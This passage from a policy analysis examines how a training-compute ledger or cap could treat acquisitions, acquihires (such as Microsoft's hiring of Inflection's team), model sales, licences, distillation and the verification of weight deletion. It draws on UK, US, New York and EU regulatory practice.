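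The regulator might still have some control over a buyer that rented its chips. It could require data centres covered by the agreement to log training by foreign customers and refuse to serve those over the cap. It could not control a buyer with its own chips abroad, so its remaining option would be to block the sale.

Deals in the opposite direction bring a lab with unaudited records into the agreement. Under a base-year-relative cap, the buyer gains if the records overstate the lab's past use, so the regulator should accept only what it can verify. Under a cumulative cap, the buyer gains if they understate it, so the regulator could instead start from a high estimate based on the lab's chips. For example, 100,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 12.6 units of training a year if they ran continuously at 40% of that rate. The buyer would have to accept that figure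 for each year of the lab's history or produce logs that supported a lower one.

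## Hiring a lab's team without buying the lab

A firm can get much of what it wants from an AI lab without buying it. In an acquihire, it hires most of the lab's team, often with a licence to the lab's technology, and leaves the company with its existing owners. (American lawyers often call this a "reverse acquihire", because in the traditional kind the firm does buy the company.)

Under the emissions rules, an acquihire does not trigger a base-year recalculation. A structural change transfers ownership or control of emitting operations, and employees are not emitting operations. If all 50 engineers at a cement works leave for a rival, the kilns and their emissions stay behind, so neither company recalculates its base year. If the rival later burns more fuel because the engineers helped it expand, the increase counts as organic growth.

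This makes sense for cement, because the rival cannot take over a kiln by hiring the people who run it. It makes less sense for AI, because labs often rent their chips, which other customers can use afterwards, and a finished training run uses no more compute. The run's lasting results are the models and the staff's knowledge, and that knowledge goes with the staff when they leave. A ledger that copied the emissions rule would record nothing even if the hiring firm continued the lab's work immediately.

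### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI, founded in March 2022, developed its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other staff. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) reports that nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees moved. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue.

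The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives more of the terms in its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The licence covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property for developing models and chatbots. It was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, and agreed to lend some of the former staff back to Inflection for a transition period. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, kept Pi running and turned to selling its technology to businesses.

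Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent".

### When a team counts as a business

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise or had just hired some people. It reasoned as follows:

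1. UK law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company does not have to change hands, and the activities can be of any size.
2. "Bare assets" are not an enterprise. A firm that buys equipment and recruits staff on the open market is growing organically.
3. The test is whether the buyer got more than it could have got by acquiring the same assets separately, and whether the extra benefit comes from their having worked together before. The CMA looks for "economic continuity" between the old activity and the new one.
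4. Microsoft acquired Inflection's core team and the team's collective know-how. In this industry, technology goes out of date quickly unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business.
5. The team continued at least Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. It arrived with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which Microsoft could not have got by hiring the same number of strangers.
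6. Microsoft had therefore acquired part of Inflection's activities.

The CMA considered the team and its know-how sufficient on their own. The licence reinforced that conclusion, which did not depend on the computing clusters.

Microsoft objected that each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. The CMA replied that most of the team had moved in practice, and that the offers had followed an agreement in which Inflection gave up its right to sue over the hiring. Microsoft also argued that the business had continued at Inflection, which still controlled Pi and its technology, but the CMA needed to find only that part of the activity had moved. Outsiders can't fully check that finding, because the published decision leaves out the staff numbers and most of the internal documents the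 CMA relied on.

The next step of the decision closely resembles a base-year recalculation. To have jurisdiction, the CMA also had to show that the deal increased Microsoft's share of some service to 25% or more. It used UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the month before the deal, and added Pi's share to Microsoft's. Microsoft had acquired neither Pi nor its users, but the CMA credited it with Pi's past traffic because the people who built Pi now worked on Copilot. The combined share was 60–70%, of which Pi contributed at most 5 percentage points. (The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's for this purpose.)

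The deal was therefore a merger under UK law. The CMA cleared it on 4 September 2024, because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. A compute regulator could adopt the CMA's test for whether a business has moved, but not its test for harm to competition. Lab B's past compute would then count the same whether or not B had been a serious competitor.

### US scrutiny of acquihires

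US law requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions of shares or assets. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. Microsoft and Inflection did not file a notice, and arguably did not have to. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the notification rules, whatever its price. Hiring staff does not require a notice either.

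On 16 January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine acquihires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* adds that Ferguson saw no single rule for when hiring becomes an acquisition and suggested that the FTC might issue guidance. In March, a senior FTC official argued that these deals clearly are acquisitions of assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026).

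In a letter of 4 February 2026, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), three senators called such deals "de facto mergers" and urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke the law. Besides the Inflection deal, they listed Amazon's with Adept, Google's with Character.AI and Windsurf, Meta's with Scale AI, and Nvidia's with the chip designer Groq. They cited a rule that requires the agencies to disregard any arrangement used to avoid notification and look at the deal's substance.

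Nvidia announced a deal with Groq in December 2025, under which it took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder and other senior staff. HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives $17 billion. The Reuters article relays a New York Times report of 9 September 2026, based on two unnamed people, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to that report, the department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, and might fine the company but would probably not undo the deal. Reuters did not confirm the report separately. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* adds that the department had reached no conclusion and might find no wrongdoing.

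HSF Kramer argues that acquihires do not in themselves break the avoidance rule. In past cases, companies used intermediaries to hold shares for them or paid in full before filing, whereas Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. HSF Kramer accepts that a licence may be non-exclusive in name only, for example, if the startup dissolves after granting it. Fridman argues that existing law can already cover acquihires, because know-how and business information are assets too. In *Acquihires and Antitrust*, the International Center for Law & Economics considers the concern about these deals misplaced.

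The CMA's test would suit a compute ledger better than the US avoidance rule because it depends on what moved and whether the work continued, rather than on the purpose of the deal's structure. A firm that hires a team for innocent reasons gains the same know-how as one that does so to keep compute off its record. Motives are also harder to prove than the job titles of the people hired.

### Four things a ledger could follow

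No published proposal appears to specify how a compute ledger should treat a hired team. Suppose instead that Lab A never bought Lab B. By the end of 2028, A has used 68 units of 10²⁶ FLOP and B has used 12, and each has a cumulative cap of 100 units. On 1 January 2029, A hires all 60 of B's staff and licenses B's models. The result depends on what the ledger tracks.

If the ledger follows the legal entity, B's 12 units stay with B, even though B no longer has a team. If A had bought B outright, the 12 units would have moved to A.

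If the ledger charges each training run to the developer that carried it out, it avoids double counting and requires no judgement about who benefits. But A then takes on none of B's training history, even if it buys B.

If it follows the models, A takes on the compute used to train the models it can now use. This counts something A clearly gained, but leaves out most of the research behind the models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went into the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

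These are shares of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. If final runs use chips twice as intensively as other work, 10% of the spending pays for about 18% of the FLOP, so B's released models account for about 2.2 of its 12 units. The estimates for the two Chinese companies also depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation, and three companies are a small sample. Still, even MiniMax's share would have to more than double for final runs to account for most of the spending.

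Much of what B's staff know therefore comes from work that is not part of any released model. They know which ideas failed at scale, so A can avoid paying to test them again. Denain and Wu similarly argue that competitors could reproduce a leading lab's results for a fraction of the cost if they learned what works.

If the ledger follows the people, A takes on all 12 units, because the team that used them now works for A.

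| What the ledger follows | A's total if it buys B | A's total if it hires B's team with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | 80 | 68 |
| Training runs | 68 | 68 |
| Models | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| People | 80 | 80 |

(The table assumes that all of B's staff stay after a purchase.)

Having the ledger follow the legal entity is the simplest way to make a buyer take on a lab's history, but it gives A a reason to hire the team instead. Either deal leaves A with nearly the same capabilities, and hiring uses 12 fewer units of its cap.

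### Charging the hiring firm for past compute

The case for charging A is that B's work continues under a new employer. If a cumulative cap is meant to limit how much a developer can build on past training, it should count training that the developer's staff carried out and learned from. The charge also prevents evasion, because a lab near its cap could otherwise let its whole team resign, join a company with an empty ledger and take a licence to the old models. Antitrust experience suggests that firms will readily use this structure, since at least six large deals have taken roughly this form since March 2024.

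The problem arises mostly under cumulative caps. Under an annual cap of 40 units, A has to fit the new team's work within the same 40 units. The same is true under a base-year-relative cap if A's base-year compute is not recalculated. Adding B's base-year compute to A's would raise A's limit from 40 to 48 and reward the hire, so the regulator should not let that compute move with B's staff.

The strongest objection to a compute charge on hiring is that it would restrict where staff can work. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring people from other firms is an important part of a free labour market. If B's 12 units were divided equally among its 60 employees, each would carry 0.2 units to a new job, and a lab with 1 unit left could hire no more than five of them. People from the labs that had used the most training compute would be the hardest to employ, even though they had no say over how much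 their employer used.

Dividing the compute equally would also be arbitrary, since an office manager would be assigned as much as the chief scientist. A log of who ran each job would help, but the person who starts a training run is rarely the only one who learns from it.

Adding the full 12 units to the record of every lab that hires a group from B would avoid having to divide them, but it would cause double counting. If B's staff split into three groups that joined three labs, and B kept its own record, 12 units of training would appear as 48. Windsurf was split in a similar way in July 2025. Google hired its chief executive, a co-founder and research staff and licensed its technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company later that month, so both could plausibly be called Windsurf's successor.

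FLOP are also a poor measure of know-how. A small experiment can teach a team more than a large run that fails for a trivial reason. Groq designs chips for running AI models, and Scale AI mainly prepares training data, so neither may have had much training compute to transfer. Yet Nvidia's deal with Groq and Meta's deal with Scale AI were each worth more than $14 billion and included hiring the company's leaders. Know-how also spreads without hiring, through publications, rumours and the study of competitors' models, and a ledger that adds compute only for hired staff would omit this.

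These objections are convincing against a ledger that follows every employee, but weaker against a charge that applies only when a working team moves together. With such a charge, the regulator doesn't have to assign a figure to any individual, and ordinary recruitment isn't charged.

### Testing a continuity rule

A continuity rule modelled on the CMA's decision could assign the startup's training compute to the hiring firm if a team moves to that firm and continues the same model development there. Fridman suggests three kinds of evidence for deciding whether a deal is an acquisition, all of which a compute regulator could use: the deal's price, the number of staff who move, and whether the hiring firm takes over the startup's old work while the startup changes direction.

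The rule is easy to apply when A hires all 60 of B's staff and licenses B's models. A's total rises from 68 to 80 units, the same as if it had bought B.

B's own total should stay at 12, because B still owns its models and can hire new staff to develop them. The regulator would mark the 12 units as shared and count them once in industry totals. If the regulator moved them off B's ledger instead, B's owners would keep all the old models and gain a fresh allowance of 100 units.

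The regulator would also have to watch what B does next. Microsoft agreed to lend staff back to Inflection, which was a practical way to keep Pi running. Under a cap, a similar agreement could let A's new employees keep training in B's name and use B's remaining 88 units. Runs by A's staff should therefore count against A, at least if A can use the results.

Suppose A hires 20 of B's 60 staff, pays B nothing and gets no rights to its technology. If the 20 come from different departments over a year and take up unrelated jobs, A has simply recruited them. If they are the whole group that trained B's models, and they start the same project at A a month later, the CMA's reasoning suggests that part of B's business has moved to A. The headcount is the same in both cases, so a fixed percentage of staff would be a poor test on its own. By comparison, about 66% of Adept's employees joined Amazon,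 according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, and Amazon also took a licence.

The amount to charge is harder to settle. B still has its models and 40 employees, and A cannot lawfully use B's code or models without a licence. A has gained only know-how, which FLOP measure worst. A regulator could presume that no charge applies without a licence, unless most of the people who trained the lab's models move together. This would let some valuable groups move without a charge, but it would protect most job changes and give A a reasonably clear rule before it makes offers.

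Suppose three founders leave Lab A and set up Lab F. They know a great deal about A's 68 units of training, but A's team, projects and models stay behind, so the continuity rule assigns none of those units to F.

A ledger that followed people might start F at 68 units and leave it only 32, which would protect established labs from new competitors. It would also create long chains of inherited compute. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and Simonyan was a leading researcher there, so Inflection would have begun in 2022 with some of DeepMind's compute history, which Microsoft would have taken on two years later.

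The founders could abuse the exemption by hiring the rest of A's team a few people at a time. The regulator would need to add up the moves from one lab to another, as the emissions rules do with small acquisitions, perhaps over two years. A team could wait for the period to end before reuniting, but by then much of its know-how would be out of date.

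## Selling, licensing and copying trained models

When a company sells a cement plant, it gives up the plant, and emissions rules move the plant's emissions to the buyer's record. A lab that sells a trained model can keep an identical copy of the weights it hands over, which are the numbers that training has set and that determine the model's outputs. If a compute ledger moved the model's training to the buyer's record in the same way, the seller could remove that training from its own record and go on using the model.

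Selling a trained model is more like selling a plant's output than selling the plant. When a mill sells steel, the emissions from making it stay in the mill's scope 1, and neither the mill nor the buyer recalculates its base year. A trained model is also the product of work that is already finished. Unlike a tonne of steel, however, a model can be in any number of places at once.

In a new example, Lab A trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. In 2029, Lab B obtains the model and trains it further with 10²⁶ FLOP.

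### New York's transfer clause

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, covered the sale of models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). If a large developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the Act's duties.

Under this clause, A's duties for the model would pass to B only if A sold B all its rights to the model. A would keep those duties if it licensed the model to B but could still use it, or if it published the weights but kept the copyright. The clause immediately follows an exemption for universities, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* interprets it as a limit on that exemption, under which a university would lose the exemption if it transferred its rights to a company.

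A compute ledger could use the same test, but the test has two gaps. It covers legal rights, not files, so A could sell its rights and keep a copy of the weights on its servers. Using that copy would be unlawful, but only B would have a reason to check. A could also sell B all its rights and have B license the model back the same day. A would then hold a new right instead of a retained one, and might escape the duties while running the model as before. A ledger rule should treat a licence back to the seller as a retained right.

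A buyer would also have needed the seller's records. The bill capped fines at 5% of the compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later violations. A buyer that had trained nothing would have had to report the cost of someone else's training run, and the clause did not require the seller to supply the figure.

The March 2026 amendment dropped this clause from the Act's definitions. The New York State Assembly's text repeals the original article and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. On the natural reading, A remains a frontier developer whatever it sells, because it trained the model. But if B bought the model and trained nothing, it would not be a frontier developer, even though it could offer the same model to the same customers.

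### Whether another firm's training counts

Like California's SB 53, the amended Act covers models trained with more than 1 unit, and counts both the original training run and later changes, including "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The text does not specify who must have trained the preceding model.

If the original run counts regardless of who carried it out, B's model has 6 units and is a frontier model. If only B's own training counts, the model has exactly 1 unit and is not a frontier model, because the Act requires more than 1 unit.

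The Act's definition of a frontier developer covers a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This suggests that B must pass the threshold with its own compute, even if the model passes it with A's included. Suppose A had used 0.8 units and B had added 0.4. Training the model would have taken 1.2 units in total, but neither lab would have passed the 1-unit threshold, so the Act might cover a frontier model that had no frontier developer.

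A court could avoid that result by reading the two definitions together, or by treating A and B as a group acting in concert if they had cooperated. The Act is not yet in force, so no court has had to decide the question. SB 53 raises the same question.

### Modified models under the EU guidelines

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the firm that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has further duties, if the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (0.1 units).

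The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts that compute and when a firm that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. (The document bears the date 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 for guidelines on the same subject, which is probably a slip.)

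The guidelines are clearer than New York's Act on the first question. If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total, whoever trained them. B's model therefore has a total of 6 units.

A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of A's 5 units is 1.67, so B's 1 unit does not make it a provider.

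The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one. However, B's modification alone used ten times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

Modest amounts of further training can also change a model a great deal. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve the model's reasoning. That is about a quarter of the compute used before it, so a separate firm doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third threshold, even though strong reasoning was the main point of the model. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant.

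If B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the fallback rule lowers the threshold for a model with systemic risk to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.033 units. B's modification is 30 times larger, so B would become a provider if A kept its figure secret, but not if A disclosed it. B therefore has a good reason to ask for the figure before signing a licence.

The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the figure for A's model could be off by 1.5 units, which is more than B's whole contribution. An error of this size could change whether B exceeds the threshold. If B had added 1.5 units, it would be below the threshold on A's estimate of 5 units but above it if the true figure were 4.

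Several firms could also change a model substantially in turn without any of them becoming a provider. If Labs C and D each add 1 unit after B, the model's training compute totals 8 units, 60% more than A used. Each addition is only a fifth of A's original training compute, and C's and D's are even smaller relative to the compute already used on the model they received. The emissions rules guard against this pattern by adding up small deals, but the guidelines do not appear to add up changes by successive modifiers.

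The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as letting most developers build on existing models without heavy duties. Even a firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the firm must also assess and reduce the modified model's risks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for smaller modifications. Responsibility implicitly falls on the original provider, so A might have to answer for changes it did not make and may not know about.

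A sale may not relieve A of its duties either. Under the guidelines, a firm that first makes its model available to another firm in the EU has placed it on the market and is its provider. A would apparently remain the provider even if it sold all its rights and deleted the weights. New York's original clause would instead have moved the duties to B.

### Counting what lies behind a model

Under the EU guidelines, a provider should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples produced by a model). If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. As exceptions, it need not count the compute for failed experiments that only taught its staff something, safety testing, publicly available synthetic data, or the training of a "parent" model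 used for distillation.

The last exception matters most for transfers. Suppose B pays to query A's model and trains a new model on the answers, instead of licensing A's weights. Generating the answers takes 0.1 units of compute and training the new model takes 1 unit. Under the guidelines B counts 1.1 units, but it would have counted 6 if it had continued from A's weights. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold therefore has a reason to distil a model instead of building on its weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose.

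*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, would close much of this gap. It sets out seven principles:

1. Count all the costs and compute that go into a project, including the training of teacher models for distillation.
2. Exclude whatever lies behind open resources that a developer obtains free from others.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society.
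4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Its main example of the first principle is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said cost less than $6 million to train. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

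DeepSeek had trained both models itself. B's case is less clear because it distils another company's model. The principles cover whatever a developer buys, so B must count the 0.1 units used to produce the answers. Whether it must also count some or all of A's 5 units depends on how far back the rule extends. B may not be able to find out how much compute A used, but the fourth principle would let it use an estimate.

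Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting open resources. The records behind an open model or dataset are often too poor to calculate the compute used to make it, and open resources form a baseline available to every developer. To prevent abuse, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and report only the remaining training. It could still wait seven months, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage in such a fast-moving field.

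The widest possible rule would count every computation in a model's causal history: the earlier training of its weights, the training of any model that generated its data, and the training of any models those depended on. Such a rule needs a stopping point. For example, tracing could end at random starting values and at data that demonstrably existed before September 2021, when the web contained far less AI-generated text.

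A causal rule closes the distillation loophole but would be hard to apply to recent web data. If B trains on recent web pages, some will contain answers from dozens of AI models, and B would have to count all the training behind each of those models. Every developer's figure would be enormous and roughly the same. A workable version would count only the models whose outputs a developer deliberately collected.

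The table gives the compute behind B's model, in units, under each rule.

| Counting rule | B trains A's licensed weights further | B trains weights that A released openly | B distils A's model through paid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 6 | 6 | 1.1 |
| *Practical Principles* | 6 | 1 | 1.1 or 6.1 |
| Full causal history | 6 | 6 | 6.1 |

### One record for training and another for lineage

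A regulator might want to know how much training a developer has done, or how much training went into a model, and no single number can measure both.

The regulator can answer the first question with an annual ledger, which records 5 units for A in 2028 and 1 unit for B in 2029. The regulator can add these entries to find that the two labs used 6 units in total, and a later sale does not change either entry.

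The answer to the second question is lineage compute, which is 5 units for every copy of A's original model and 6 for every copy of B's version. If B runs its version on 1,000 servers, adding the copies' lineage compute together would give 6,000 units, although the labs used only 6. Adding A's 5 to B's 6 counts A's training run twice, and adding B's 6 to the ledger total of 6 gives 12, twice what the labs used.

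Emissions accounts have the same division. Companies' scope 1 figures can be added together without double counting, because each tonne comes from one company's sources. Adding scope 3 figures can count the same tonne more than once, because a steel mill's emissions can appear in the accounts of both the carmaker that buys the steel and the taxi firm that buys the car. Lineage compute resembles the supplier emissions in scope 3.

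Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna designed their E-liability method to avoid that double counting. Each company records the emissions it causes and those it takes on with its purchases, assigns them to its products, and passes them to the customer with each sale. Suppose a mill emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make 50 tonnes of steel, and a carmaker buys 10 tonnes of the steel. The carmaker takes on 20 tonnes of emissions and the mill keeps 80, and the total stays at 100 tonnes however often the steel is resold.

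The method works because the mill cannot sell the same tonne of steel twice, whereas a lab can sell the same model to ten customers. If A passed all 5 units to each of them and recorded zero for itself, the customers' balances would add up to 50 units. If it divided the 5 units among them, each would record 0.5 despite having the whole model. Each new customer would lower that figure and make the model appear less capable.

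A ledger can still use half of the method. The record of a model's past training should pass to whoever receives the model, as the record of emissions from making steel passes to the steel's buyer, but the seller should not be able to subtract that training from its own total.

For this to work, the record has to list individual training runs, not just a total. Suppose Lab C also licenses A's original model, adds 0.5 units and licenses the result to B. B now has one model with a lineage of 6 units and another with 5.5. Both include A's run, so the two models together took 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5 units of training, not the 11.5 you get by adding their lineages. An auditor can spot the shared run only if each run has its own identifier, which the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend could supply.

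### Four ways to pass on a model

The table shows four ways of transferring A's model to B, which then does its own training. For distillation, it counts the compute used to generate the answers as B's, because B requested them for its training.

| Transfer | Training charged to A | Training charged to B | Lineage of the model A still has | Lineage of B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, after which A deletes its copies | 5 | 1 | None | 6 |
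| Non-exclusive licence | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Open release | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Distillation | 5 | 1.1 | 5 | 6.1 |

The charge to A is the same in every row because nothing A later does with the model can undo the training. Even if A sells the model and deletes its own copy, it keeps the money, the code and its staff's experience. Losing the model is some reason to reduce the charge, but if deletion cleared the record, A could repeatedly train and sell models without ever reaching a cumulative cap.

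It is harder to decide what to count toward B's total. If a cumulative cap counts only the training that each lab carries out, a lab with 1 unit left can license A's model, add its last unit and have a model that took 6 units to make. If the cap is meant to limit what a developer can build on, the regulator should count A's 5 units toward B's total as well and mark them as shared, as it would for a hired team under a continuity rule.

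If a cap is set relative to base-year use, selling, licensing or copying a trained model should not move compute from one company's base-year figure to another's. Suppose company A trained a model in the base year and the cap is four times base-year use. If each licence added 5 units to the customer's base-year figure, each customer's limit would rise by 20 units. Ten licences would raise the customers' combined limit by 200 units from a single training run.

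A licence can also let B fine-tune the model remotely while the weights stay on A's servers, which makes it less obvious who modified the model. The EU guidelines suggest that an important factor may be who controls the weights, which points to A. More recent guidance from the EU's AI Office also considers who has operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Control of the weights would be a poor test for a ledger, because B could do all its training through A's service and record none of it. The ledger should attribute the compute to the lab that orders the training and supplies the data.

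Open release spreads the model most widely, and everyone who downloads it has a model with a lineage of 5 units. Charging each of them those 5 units under a cumulative cap would make little sense, because a small lab that downloaded 20 such models to compare them would use up a cap of 100 units before training anything. The exemption in *Practical Principles* is reasonable for the charge, but it should not extend to the lineage record. If a law limits the compute behind a single model, B's version has 6 units behind it however B got the weights.

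Distillation is the hardest to detect, because no file of weights changes hands. New York's bill of March 2025 defined any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little compute the distillation took. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that the version signed in December 2025 applied this only to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. B's distilled model is a new model, not a modification of A's, so A's 5 units probably do not count towards the threshold.

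The earlier approach did not require knowing A's compute, since it was enough to show that the teacher was a frontier model. But the distilled model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and it is unclear whether a model that matches its teacher at programming and little else would qualify. If a ledger instead counts the teacher's full lineage, a lab that trained on a hundred of A's answers would record the same 5 units as one that trained on a billion. A ledger could set a minimum, such as a share of the training data, below which the teacher does not count.

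A's sales records would provide some evidence of undeclared distillation, because they show which customers buy unusually large numbers of answers. A regulator could compare these records with what those customers report. *Training Compute Thresholds* also recommends investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Undeclared distillation would produce such a result, but so would a better algorithm, so unusually good performance is only a reason to look further.

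### Evidence of deletion

Of the four transfers, only a sale with deletion would leave A without the model. A regulator would have to verify the deletion if the law limited the models a developer may hold, or if A's duties for the model ended once it had no copy.

Nobody can prove that no copy exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The most a regulator can do is make a hidden copy unlikely and risky to use. It could ask A for the following:

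- a list of every copy, including backups, versions saved during training, and copies with cloud companies and customers
- storage and transfer logs from before the sale, which an auditor could compare with the list
- a list of all models that A has fine-tuned or distilled from the one it sold, and their deletion as well
- confirmation from each cloud company that it has deleted its copies
- a signed statement from a senior executive, with penalties if it is false

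The logs matter most and are the hardest to produce afterwards. If A never recorded who copied the weights, an auditor can confirm that the known copies are gone but cannot tell whether there were others. The rule would therefore have to require logging from the start of training. New York's amended Act already requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and the controls they use for this could also generate the logs.

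Encryption would make the task easier. If A had always stored the weights encrypted, it could make any forgotten backup useless by destroying the keys. But A has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the auditor would still need to check the machines that had run it.

Models derived from the one sold need as much attention as the original. If A deletes the model it sold but keeps a smaller one distilled from it, A has kept much of what the 5 units produced. Licences granted before the sale also need attention, because a customer that already has the weights can go on using them. A could sell the model, delete its own copies and buy access from that customer.

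The buyer, B, has paid for exclusive use and loses money if the seller, A, secretly keeps the model, so B has its own reasons to demand logs and inspections. B would have no such reasons if the sale was meant to clear A's record and both labs expected to share the model afterwards. An auditor should be most suspicious when the price is low, the labs work together, or they have common owners.

The ledger should keep listing the model under both labs until A produces this evidence. If A later trained a replacement from scratch, the ledger would add that run's compute to A's total. If A had a model of similar ability but no training run large enough to explain it, that would suggest A had kept a copy.
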